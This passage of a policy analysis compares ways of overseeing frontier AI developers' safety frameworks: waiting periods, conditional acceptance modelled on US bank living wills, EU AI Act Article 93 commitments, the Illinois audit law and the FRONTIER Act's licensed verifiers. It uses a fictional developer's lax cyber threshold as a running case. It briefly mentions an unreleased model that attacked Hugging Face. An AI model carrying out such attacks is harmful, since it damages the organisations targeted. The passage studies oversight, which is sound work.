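David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned in June that restricting the best American models would put the country's lead at risk (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)). A month's delay matters more in AI than in most industries, since a rival may release a better model in that time. Chinese developers that publish their weights wouldn't have to wait for the US government. An article from the American Enterprise Institute says that licensing also tends to protect established companies from new ones (AEI). OpenAI could afford to keep a team of experts in Washington while officials tested its model, but a start-up might not.

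These drawbacks depend heavily on which models have to wait. If the rule covers only models that clearly surpass anything on the market, most of the 47 releases a year would be exempt, and rivals with comparable models would face the same delay. A developer can also run its own tests during the wait. OpenAI said it was using the GPT-5.6 preview to test its safeguards on real users, and the model reached the public 13 days after the preview began.

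A waiting period is useful even if officials find nothing, because trusted partners can use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before criminals get it. This is a good argument for a short wait on models with strong cyber abilities, but a much weaker one for models that are dangerous in other ways, since a hospital can't use early access to make its patients immune to a new pathogen. The head start also goes only to the chosen partners, so a small foreign bank that isn't on the list faces the same attackers on release day with no preparation.

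A 30-day wait seems manageable for a few models a year, provided the regulator keeps to it. A company can plan around a known date much more easily than around an open-ended negotiation.

### The ten-grid threshold during a wait

Notice alone would change very little for the fictional developer. It would tell the regulator about its two-week plan and carry it out.

With a fixed wait of 30 days, officials could see the ten-grid threshold and the test results within a few days. They would then have time to ask what the model can do to ordinary companies and to follow up if the answer was evasive. If they could publish a warning, companies would have nearly a month to strengthen their defences. But the developer's board has accepted the risk, and unless it changes its mind, the model goes on sale on day 30.

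An extendable wait would delay it longer. Suppose the regulator demands the full test records on day 30, the developer produces them in two weeks, and a further 30 days then begin. The regulator now has until about day 74 to go to court, but the extra time is of limited use unless the law gives it grounds to object. If the only duty is to write a framework and follow it, as in California, the judge will find that the developer has done both. If the law forbids unreasonable risk, as SB 1047 would have done, the developer's own tests are strong evidence against the developer.

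Under the US order, the developer would not have to involve the government before launch. Officials might impose export controls after launch, but these took three days with Fable, and a similar delay would give criminals a short time to use the model. If the developer published the weights, the framework would not cover the model.

The wait would be more useful against a developer that had a sensible threshold but tested its model without ordinary hacking tools. Officials with access to the model could add the tools and run the test themselves, but they would have to do it before the wait ended. If they were busy with another company's launch, the model would go on sale on day 30, and the developer could truthfully tell its customers that the government had had it for a month and raised no objection.

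## Conditional acceptance

Under conditional acceptance, the regulator accepts a framework or a release on stated terms. If officials find a danger during a waiting period, they can impose terms without stopping the release. For example, they might give the developer 30 days to fix a bad threshold and limit who can use the model until then. If the developer doesn't meet the terms, officials can tighten the limits or make it withdraw the model. If officials don't respond before the release date, the developer can release the model without any terms.

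Conditional acceptance differs from conditional approval because a company does not have to wait for permission. The EU, for example, sometimes approves a new medicine before all the trial results are in, provided that the company completes the trials, but the company cannot sell the medicine until it has that approval.

A finding of "not deficient" means the regulator looked for serious defects and reported none. The developer therefore has nothing to fix, but the regulator hasn't endorsed the framework.

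Conditional acceptance doesn't require a breach, so a regulator can use it against a bad framework even if the developer has followed that framework perfectly. A settlement, by contrast, follows an alleged breach. In 2018, for example, Wells Fargo accepted a cap on its total assets after its staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission.

### How US regulators review living wills

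US bank resolution plans, known as living wills, are the best precedent for conditional acceptance. After Lehman Brothers' unplanned bankruptcy made the 2008 financial crisis worse, Congress required large banks to plan how they could go bankrupt in an orderly way. Each bank writes its own plan, as an AI developer writes its own framework. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) then review the plan but never formally approve it, and the bank keeps operating during the review.

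Two rules in the government's online code of regulations set out the steps, eCFR's *Review of resolution plans; resubmission of deficient resolution plans* and eCFR's *Failure to cure deficiencies on resubmission of a resolution plan*:

1. The bank files its plan.
2. The regulators reply within 12 months, unless they agree that extenuating circumstances justify a delay. They list the weaknesses they found or confirm that they found none.
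3. If a weakness raises questions about whether the plan would work, they call it a "shortcoming". The bank should deal with it by its next plan, or they may treat it as a deficiency.
4. If a weakness could undermine the plan, they call it a "deficiency". The bank normally has 90 days to submit a revised plan and explain why it would now work.
5. If the revision is late or inadequate, they may impose stricter financial requirements or restrict the bank's growth and activities until it fixes the problem.
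6. If the bank still hasn't fixed it after two years, they may order the bank to sell parts of its business.

The FDIC and the Federal Reserve must agree before they can declare a deficiency or impose a penalty. In 2014 the FDIC judged that the 2013 plans of eleven large banks weren't credible, but the Federal Reserve didn't join it, so the banks faced no penalties.

### The 2016 results

In April 2016 the regulators jointly found that five of the eight largest US banks had plans that weren't credible or wouldn't allow an orderly bankruptcy. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016) lists Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. Only the FDIC made that finding about Goldman Sachs, and only the Federal Reserve made it about Morgan Stanley, so neither bank had a joint deficiency to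 fix. Citigroup's plan had only shortcomings.

The five banks had until 1 October to fix their plans, and four did. Wells Fargo fixed one of its three deficiencies, but not to the regulators' satisfaction the other two, which concerned its legal structure and services shared between its businesses. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016), the regulators barred it from setting up international bank entities or buying any non-bank company, and warned that they would cap its non-bank and broker-dealer assets if its next revision failed.

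The regulators accepted that revision and lifted the restrictions in April 2017 (Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies*, 2017), just over four months after imposing them. But Wells Fargo had filed the original plan in July 2015, so it had operated for almost 22 months without a plan that satisfied both regulators.

### Later rounds

The regulators haven't jointly found a deficiency at any of the eight banks since then:

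| Plans filed | Results | Approximate months | Banks with deficiencies | Banks with lesser weaknesses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | April 2016 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| July 2017 | December 2017 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| July 2019 | December 2019 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| July 2021 | November 2022 | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| July 2023 | June 2024 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| July 2025 | May 2026 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The process seems to have changed the banks as well as their plans. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce joint determinations for living wills* (2017) notes that banks had modified their corporate structures so that investors could bear losses in an orderly way.

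Banks also fixed most of their shortcomings. All four banks with shortcomings in 2017 had dealt with them by the next round, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies find no deficiencies in resolution plans from the largest banks* (2019). In that round, six banks had shortcomings in their ability to produce reliable data in a crisis, and all six fixed them in their 2021 plans.

Citigroup was slower to fix its problems. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2022) describes a further shortcoming in Citigroup's data management, an issue the Federal Reserve had already raised in a 2020 enforcement action. The issue was still unresolved in June 2024, when the regulators disagreed about the severity of a weakness in Citigroup's latest plan. The FDIC called it a deficiency and the Federal Reserve called it a shortcoming, and under their rule the milder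 finding stood (Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review*, 2024). In *Statement by Vice Chairman Travis Hill*, Hill (2024) explained that he voted against the FDIC's finding because the underlying data problems were already the subject of several enforcement actions.

### Secrecy and delay

In *Resolution Plans* (2016), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the early reviews because the regulators hadn't disclosed how they decided whether a plan was credible. Nearly all of the eight larger banks GAO interviewed thought the standard was subjective. Their feedback letters gave no assurance that fixing the listed weaknesses would be enough, and confidentiality rules stopped the banks from comparing letters.

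The reviews were also slow, taking about nine months on average and as long as 13 for plans filed between 2012 and 2014. Banks had to file every year, so the largest submitted their 2014 plans before receiving comments on their 2013 plans.

The reviews were slow, and the work was also expensive. GAO counted 144 Federal Reserve staff assigned to plan reviews, and the larger companies estimated that preparing a single plan cost between $500,000 and $105 million.

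The regulators accepted the recommendations in GAO's report, dated 12 April 2016. On 13 April, they announced a public explanation of their approach, the Federal Reserve's *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)*. The largest banks now file every two years.

### Terms that an AI regulator could check

Bank regulators could give Wells Fargo 22 months because a bad living will does no harm until the bank fails. A bad cyber threshold can do harm on the day a model is released, so an AI regulator would have to set its first terms within days, based on whatever flaws it could find in that time.

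Terms can partly make up for a short review. An official who suspects that a developer's test was too weak can require another one, without having to prove first that the model is dangerous. But officials need to be able to check whether the developer has met each term, and some terms lose most of their value if anyone can download the model's weights:

| Term | How officials could check it | If the weights are already public |
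|---|---|---|
| Sell access only to verified customers | Inspect customer records and try to open a false account | Anyone can run a copy |
| Repeat a test with better tools by a set date | Read the transcripts or rerun the test | The test may reveal a danger that nobody can remove |
| Revise a threshold | Read the new text and ask what a model just below it could do | The change helps only with future models |
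| Report misuse every month | Compare the reports with server logs | The developer can't see most of the misuse |
| Renew the acceptance by a review date | Check that the developer has applied and met the other terms | Ending the acceptance leaves the copies in use |

A condition such as "improve monitoring" would be hard to check, because the developer could point to almost any change as an improvement. A better condition would require the monitoring software to catch a set share of attacks in a test that the regulator keeps secret.

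The regulator should also specify in advance what would end the acceptance. Obvious triggers are a missed deadline, a failed repeat test, false information from the developer, or a serious incident that the terms should have prevented. An upgrade that makes the model much more capable should at least lead to new terms. The regulator could respond in stages, first stopping sales to new customers and ordering a full withdrawal only if the problem continued.

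Bank regulators have to agree on a penalty each time, which makes it easy to do nothing. An AI law could instead make conditional acceptance lapse automatically when a developer misses a deadline. The developer would then have to ask for an extension and show why it deserved one.

### Conditions after the weights are public

A bank regulator can order a bank to sell a business years later because the business still exists and the bank still owns it. An AI developer can't recall published weights, and people who have downloaded them can often remove the built-in safeguards with further training. An AI regulator can still fine the developer or set terms for its next model, but it can't restore customer checks on the model already published.

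The developer would have to meet any important terms before publishing a model's weights. The regulator could first let the developer sell access through its own servers, then allow it to publish the weights once the model had passed a repeat test. This would delay the developer and frustrate researchers who need the weights, so it makes sense only where the possible harm is severe. It also wouldn't protect against theft, which could make the weights public.

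### Binding commitments under Article 93

Article 93 of the EU AI Act is the closest thing to conditional acceptance in current AI law. Before requiring a developer to act, the European Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with it. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission may make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. The developer gets more certainty than a bank does, and the article doesn't require it to admit a breach. But the developer can refuse to offer commitments, in which case the Commission has to use its other powers.

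Article 93 of the AI Act doesn't specify when the Commission may reopen such a case. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets it reopen one if the facts change, or if the company breaks its commitments or gave incomplete or misleading information. The AI Act's article on fines covers failure to carry out a measure that the Commission requested under Article 93, but doesn't separately list broken commitments. The Commission could make disputes less likely by stating a review date and the consequences of a breach in each decision.

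The Commission doesn't appear to have made any AI developer's commitments binding yet, but it has done this with online platforms. In April 2024 it opened a case over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, and threatened an interim order suspending the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. It also promised to withdraw them permanently, and the Commission made that promise binding in August, 105 days after opening the case. That would be very slow for an AI release, but the threat of an interim order worked much faster.

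Neither California's law nor New York's clearly lets officials attach terms to a framework. The federal government obtained terms from OpenAI for the limited preview of GPT-5.6, but no statute set out what the government could ask for or how OpenAI could appeal.

### Approval by another name

One objection to conditional acceptance is that it gradually turns into approval. Jonathan Gould, the US Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks and sits on the FDIC's board, thinks something like this has happened with living wills. Gould (2026) abstained from the board's vote on the latest feedback letters and called the process "extralegal". He complained that expensive capital and liquidity requirements had first appeared in letters and guidance, with no notice or opportunity to comment. Regulators first asked for plans, then wanted banks to show that they could carry them out,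 and now want a system for assuring that they can.

Outsiders may also mistake acceptance for approval. *The Long Journey to “Adequate”* (2017), a law review article, reports that regulators "finally approved" Wells Fargo's plan, but they had decided only that the bank had fixed the listed defects. They said this decision did not apply to any future plan.

Supporters can reply that the default still matters, because banks could stay open while they waited for a letter, even when it took 17 months. Gould's complaint is mostly about how regulators create requirements, and a law could address much of it by making regulators tie each term to a defect in that developer's file, give written reasons and set an expiry date. The law could also require them to consult the public and make a rule before applying the same term to every developer. Developers should be able to appeal, but the terms would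 have to apply during the appeal. Otherwise, a developer could avoid them by appealing until the model was already widely available.

Even with these limits, cautious developers would feel pressure to get officials' agreement first, as they do with the US pre-release reviews. A reckless developer could still go ahead if officials missed its filing.

### Whether regulators would enforce the terms

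Critics can also argue that regulators will set terms and then fail to enforce them. Of the eight largest banks, only Wells Fargo has faced restrictions over its living will, and they were mild. In September 2026, regulators expressed "significant uncertainty" about whether American Express's plan would work but found no deficiency (Sanneh, *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will*, 2026). They reached that conclusion almost a year after the bank filed the plan (Federal Reserve, *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for 15 banking organizations*, 2026).

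In June 2026, the FDIC proposed giving up some of its leverage over a separate set of resolution plans, which cover insured banks rather than their parent companies. It would no longer judge whether these plans are credible or be able to demand a new one. Banks that passed a voluntary test would pay slightly less for deposit insurance (Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule*, 2026).

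But penalties can also be rare because companies comply before they face one. Four of the five banks fixed their deficiencies by the deadline, and Wells Fargo fixed its remaining deficiencies after the first penalty. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026) reports that all four banks with derivatives-related weaknesses in 2023 have since dealt with them. The main exception is Citigroup's data problems, for which regulators were already using other enforcement tools.

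This record is encouraging, but it relies on the regulators' own judgment of what counts as fixed. GAO noted in 2016 that no company had used its plan to go through bankruptcy. When Credit Suisse was failing in 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by UBS instead of using Credit Suisse's resolution plan. An AI regulator could verify some repairs more easily, since it could rerun a cyber test without waiting for a disaster.

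An AI developer might be more willing to resist, however, because it could make most of its sales in the months before a regulator decided on a penalty. The regulator would need the power to restrict sales quickly, since the developer might see a fine two years later as an ordinary business expense.

### The ten-grid threshold with terms attached

Suppose the fictional developer files its framework and test results when it announces the release, and the law lets the regulator impose any terms needed to keep the risk acceptably low. An official notices the ten-grid threshold on day 3. On day 10 the regulator accepts the release, but only if the developer keeps the weights private and sells access to verified customers. By day 44 the developer must also add a threshold for attacks on ordinary companies and matching safeguards, or stop selling the model.

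The model goes on sale on day 14, and security teams can use it to find flaws in their own systems. A few criminals will probably get past the customer checks, but far fewer than if anyone could buy access, and the developer can close their accounts when it catches them. The board's willingness to accept the risk no longer decides how the model is released, as it did when the regulator could only comment or delay the release.

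This depends on the regulator acting within two weeks. If it says nothing until day 20, the model will already be on sale without restrictions, and if the developer has published the weights, customer checks will be useless. If the regulator followed the banks' early timetable, it would find the defect after about nine months and then give the developer another 90 days to fix it.

Article 93 would be less reliable, because the developer's board sees nothing wrong with the threshold and so has little reason to offer commitments. The Commission would probably have to threaten an interim order first, as it did with TikTok.

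If the developer had a sensible threshold but had tested its model without ordinary hacking tools, the regulator could require a new test within ten days and limit access to verified customers until it saw the result. The regulator would only need to show that the first test had left out tools any attacker would use, not that the model was dangerous.

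## Auditors and licensed verifiers in the regulator's place

Conditional acceptance works only if officials find the flaw before the release date, and few governments have the staff to do that for every model. A law could instead require each developer to hire an outside private body to do this work. Officials would oversee that body, for example by licensing it, and would rarely need to judge a framework themselves.

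An audit of adherence checks only whether the developer followed its own framework, while an assessment of adequacy judges whether the framework is good enough. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, compares the difference to marking an essay, where a professor can see at a glance whether the student answered the question but has to work to judge the argument.

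Illinois will require audits of whether developers follow their safety frameworks. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would add assessments of whether the biggest developers' frameworks are adequate. Neither requires a developer to have a good report before it releases a model, so a late report doesn't delay the release.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the act largely copies California's list of framework topics, but that Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit. The duties to publish a framework and to hire an auditor every year both begin on 1 January 2028, or later for companies that grow large enough for the act to cover them.

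Illinois requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result. The state doesn't license auditors or approve the developer's choice, so at first only the developer decides whether an auditor is competent.

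The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act doesn't mention staff interviews or access to the models.

In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's framework section, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. That section requires the developer to follow its framework and bans misleading statements, so the audit covers more than the framework itself.

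The report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer sends the same redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Under the Act, officials who ask to see the report still get only a redacted version. The Attorney General would probably need a subpoena to see the rest.

A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. The Act has no penalty for an auditor who does the job badly. It also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which are well developed for company accounts but barely exist for AI safety frameworks.

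Even so, the audit could solve a problem that arose in California when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and had to rely on published documents. An auditor could read the internal records and report a breach that no outsider would have noticed, and the Attorney General could then sue over it.

### The FRONTIER Act's thresholds and status

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party. The House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December Trahan had produced a revised version, which Obernolte had not formally joined. A rival bill, the MONITOR Act, would also use private verifiers, but a developer would need approval before each release. Another rival,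 the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies.

The July text of FRONTIER would have stopped states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas including third-party audits, so Illinois might not have been able to enforce its audit requirement. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. The details below come from the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

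The bill uses the same computing threshold as California, 10^26 operations, and then divides developers by size:

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER audit | FRONTIER assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years |
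| Examiner | A competent third party | A competent third party | A licensed verifier |
| Subject | Compliance with the Act's framework section | Compliance with the developer's framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| First recipient | Developer | Developer | Government and developer at the same time |

The largest developers would need both the audit and the assessment. King points out that the assessment would cover only companies that pass both the revenue and spending thresholds, so a research company that had spent well over $10 billion but had nothing to sell would escape it. Such a company would also escape the audit. King also objects that officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

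### How the federal system would work

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and would review them every year. The requirements would have to cover a list of topics much like California's. The power looks broader than New York's, because a "minimum requirement" could plausibly include a maximum level for a cyber threshold. But Hashim and colleagues describe the revised bill as having no binding federal safety standards, so officials might not use the power this way.

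Each large developer would also send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from internal use of its models every three months, unless the two agreed on another schedule. California collects similar summaries, but the Under Secretary would have to review the federal ones.

For the largest developers, the assessment of adequacy would go through these steps:

1. A would-be verifier submits a plan of its methods, staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary can license it only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate.
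2. The developer hires a licensed verifier and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The verifier also examines the risks of models that only the developer's own staff use.
3. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously. The report lists any deficiencies and recommends corrections.
4. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or will do in response. The verifier has another seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
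5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government its framework and the verifier's opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report.

If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the verifier has seven days to report that too. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, including one to check another verifier's findings.

Sending the report to the developer and officials at the same time improves on the Illinois approach. After reading the final report, a developer can't press its verifier to soften a finding, because officials already have the text. The developer could still apply pressure during drafting.

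The bill is much weaker on what happens after a verifier reports. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or answer its report, but the bill doesn't clearly require the developer to carry out the recommendations. It calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but this phrase appears among the rules for verifiers, and a developer would argue that it applies only to verifiers.

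The definition of adequacy is also looser than it sounds, because mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 5 percent chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million, so the model passes. It would pass even if the developer had refused to install a $10 million filter that would halve the risk, because the definition compares only total benefits with total risk. A verifier could still recommend the filter but would have trouble calling it necessary.

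### The power to suspend a model

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power covers development and internal use as well as release, so it could apply to an unreleased model like the one that attacked Hugging Face. A verifier that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem first, unless there was no time. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days and needs written findings, and the Secretary can renew it only with new findings. The developer can ask for a hearing, where the government must show that the evidence supports the order. It can also challenge a final order in court. Violations cost up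 to $10 million a day, and deliberate ones could lead to prison.

This would be the government's only lawful way to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. In June, officials used export controls against Fable 5 without explanation. If they feared such a risk, they couldn't have done that under this arrangement, though they could perhaps still have used the controls for another stated reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign government.

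### The argument for private verifiers

King's essay makes the best case for the bill. Verifiers could recruit former engineers from AI companies, insurance specialists and staff from AI safety institutes, and could presumably pay them more than a government office can. A verifier that already knew a developer's systems wouldn't have to start from scratch on each new model. It could also change its tests without waiting for Congress. Some sceptics came round to the bill. King reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called an earlier draft "net-negative as written" but the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

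The idea draws on a proposal for "regulatory markets" that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published in April 2023. Under the proposal, a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators. Companies must buy regulation from one of them, and the regulators compete to find the best way to reach those outcomes. The FRONTIER Act gives its verifiers less power, since they make recommendations but can't order a developer to do anything.

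Competition between private regulators needs a good measure of success. If they oversaw self-driving cars, a government could count crashes per million miles and take away a regulator's licence if the cars it oversaw crashed too often. But if AI catastrophes are as rare as everyone hopes, a careless verifier and a careful one could have identical records for years, and the careless one would probably be cheaper. King rightly argues that no developer wants a verifier known for being slow or incompetent, but a developer may be happy with one that is quick, competent and lenient.

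To address this, the bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it passed turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had found the problem and recommended a good enough fix. Verifiers therefore have a strong reason to report weaknesses. They may report too many, since a long list of recommendations protects their licences.

Using verifiers would save the government less work than one might expect. Probably fewer than ten companies would count as very large, so officials would oversee a few verifiers when they might otherwise have read a few frameworks. They would also have to judge whether each verifier's methods were adequate, which requires much of the expertise the verifiers were meant to supply. Verifiers would mainly spare officials the long, detailed work of reading records and running tests. King notes that an earlier draft would have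 given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a role in this system and $100 million a year, and thinks Congress should still invest heavily in the Center.

### Who pays the auditor

The most obvious objection is that the developer chooses and pays the body that judges it. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which already required polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the state's environmental regulator.

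Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants over two years. They chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 to pick and pay their own auditors as before. Plants in the new system got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

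Under the old system, auditors falsely reported many readings as just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59 percent. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants.

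The random choice of plants makes this unusually strong evidence that the rules caused the change. But the researchers introduced several reforms together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. The US proposals contain only parts of the package:

| Gujarat reform | Illinois audit | FRONTIER assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | No, the developer chooses | No, the developer chooses among licensed verifiers |
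| Fixed fee from a central pool | No, but pay can't depend on the result | No, though officials must write conflict-of-interest rules |
| Repeat measurements | No | The Under Secretary can order them |
| Reward for accuracy | No | No, but a bad verifier can lose its licence |

Illinois has banned the crudest form of pressure, a bonus for each clean report, but Gujarat's auditors were under pressure without one because a plant could hire somebody else the next year. An AI verifier would be under more pressure, because there are so few very large developers that losing one as a client could halve its income. The bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, and it would be odd to describe such a firm that way. TRUSTe, the privacy programme that failed to carry out more than 1,000 promised reviews, also depended on fees from the companies it checked.

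A technician can repeat a pollution reading and compare the result with the auditor's. Officials can have someone rerun a cyber test in much the same way, but two honest verifiers could disagree about whether an AI developer's safety framework is adequate, and no measurement would settle the disagreement. Repeat checks would therefore catch false test results more reliably than lenient judgments. Assigning verifiers at random and paying them centrally would reduce the temptation to be lenient. Both measures seem easy to add to the bill, and the administrative cost would be trivial because there are only a few developers.

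### Too few verifiers, and too many people to blame

Firms able to do this work may not exist yet. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives people roughly a year and a half to build the expertise. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force, the SI Force, wants frontier developers to hire external safety auditors much sooner, by 31 December 2026.

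The FRONTIER Act deals with a shortage of verifiers by delaying the duty to hire one. The largest developers would have at least a year to comply after the government licensed a verifier with room for a client. If no applicant qualified, the duty would never begin. If only one did, officials would hesitate to revoke its licence because nobody could replace it. Under the bill, GAO would report on the market every year, which would at least reveal such a problem.

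Private verification can also blur responsibility. After a disaster, the developer could point to a favourable report, the verifier to its approved methods and the government to the verifier. The July bill makes this worse by giving licensed verifiers almost complete immunity from lawsuits. A victim could sue only over death or serious physical injury caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. A hospital couldn't sue the verifier over data lost in an attack, for example.

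Without the immunity, few firms would risk a billion-dollar claim for the fee from one assessment. But it also removes the threat of being sued, which helps keep other auditors careful. Limiting damages to a multiple of the fee would be a better compromise, because a careless verifier would lose money even if it kept its licence. The bill doesn't give the developer similar immunity, so a favourable report might help its defence but wouldn't end a case against it.

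### The ten-grid threshold before an auditor and a verifier

In an adherence audit, the auditor would find that the fictional developer ran every test, recorded the results honestly and obtained the board's approval. An Illinois auditor might question a public claim that cyber risk was low, but a careful developer wouldn't make that claim. The developer could then show customers an independent report of full compliance, which would make the threshold look more respectable.

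A competent verifier would reach the opposite conclusion. It would judge the framework itself and quickly see that no model will ever trigger the cyber safeguards. The developer could reply that most attacks on ordinary companies cause far less than $1 billion in damage, but a single attack through a widely used software supplier could easily cause more. The developer could also argue that the new model's benefits outweigh its risks, but the framework would allow every later, more dangerous model too. A verifier that approved the framework would risk losing its licence.

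If the developer has used this threshold for a while, the verifier should have reported it months before the two-week countdown begins. If the threshold is new, the verifier could warn the government within a week of finding it. In either case, the developer can answer that its board disagrees, accept a damning opinion and release the model on day 14. Only the Secretary's emergency power could stop the release. The Secretary could issue a provisional order in time, but would have to decide that the catastrophic risk was imminent, and a cautious Secretary might wait for an actual attack.

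The outcome could also depend on the developer's size. If its revenue were $600 million a year, it would earn $1.8 billion over three years, short of the $5 billion that triggers an assessment. The FRONTIER Act would then require only the audit, which the developer would pass.

If the developer had a sensible threshold but tested its model without ordinary hacking tools, an auditor could object only if the framework had promised realistic tests. A verifier could add the tools and rerun the test, because the bill gives it access to the developer's systems.

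## What each design yields and costs compared with full approval

A licensed verifier can examine a framework as closely as an approving agency would, but the developer can still release its model over the verifier's objections. The other designs combine scrutiny and leverage in different proportions. The hard case is again the fictional developer with the ten-grid cyber threshold, which files on the day it announces a release two weeks away. If officials are competent and reasonably quick, the designs compare like this:

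| Design | Scrutiny | Leverage | Government workload | On silence | The ten-grid model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certified publication | Public readers only | Embarrassment | None | Proceeds | On sale on day 14 |
| Minimum contents | Public readers, on every listed topic | Fines for lies or broken promises | Very low | Proceeds | On sale on day 14 |
| Comply or explain | Public readers, with departures marked | Public criticism | Low, once the standard exists | Proceeds | On sale on day 14, flaw disclosed |
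| Confidential filing | Officials, if they read the file | Questions and referrals | Low | Proceeds | On sale on day 14 |
| Endorsed code | Officials, against common measures | A stronger case in a later dispute | Low to medium | Proceeds | On sale on day 14 |
| Reports to the AI Office | High, including test transcripts | High but slow | Medium | Proceeds | On sale on day 14, perhaps restricted later |
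| Comment without veto | High | Low, more if published | Medium | Proceeds | On sale on day 14, perhaps with a public warning |
| Extendable waiting period | High if officials run tests | Delay, then a court case | High | Proceeds after the wait | On sale between day 30 and about day 74, unless a court objects |
| Conditional acceptance | High | High | High | Proceeds without terms | On sale on day 14, to verified customers only |
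| Adherence audit | High on adherence, none on adequacy | Evidence for a prosecutor | Very low | Proceeds | On sale on day 14, with a clean audit |
| Licensed verifier | High | A damning opinion, with an emergency order in reserve | Low | Proceeds | On sale on day 14, unless the government suspends it |
| Full approval | High if staff are skilled | Highest | Highest | Waits | Off the market until the developer fixes the framework |

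### Why there is no single ladder

Leverage mostly increases down the list as far as conditional acceptance, but scrutiny doesn't increase with it. A confidential file that replaces publication may bring more scrutiny but less leverage, because outsiders can't put pressure on the developer.

The ranking of these designs also depends on the flaw to be caught. A threshold set at ten power grids is as easy to spot in a published framework as in a private filing. But if the flaw is a test run without ordinary hacking tools, a confidential file is more useful than a published framework, and a verifier who can rerun the test is more useful than either.

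Full approval doesn't always bring the most scrutiny, since a good verifier would examine a framework more closely than an agency with no cyber specialists would.

Only conditional acceptance and full approval let officials change the terms of sale before day 14 simply because the framework is inadequate. If officials are slow, conditional acceptance lets a dangerous model be released, while full approval delays safe models as well. US chemical regulation shows how serious such delays can become.

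### New chemicals before and after 2016

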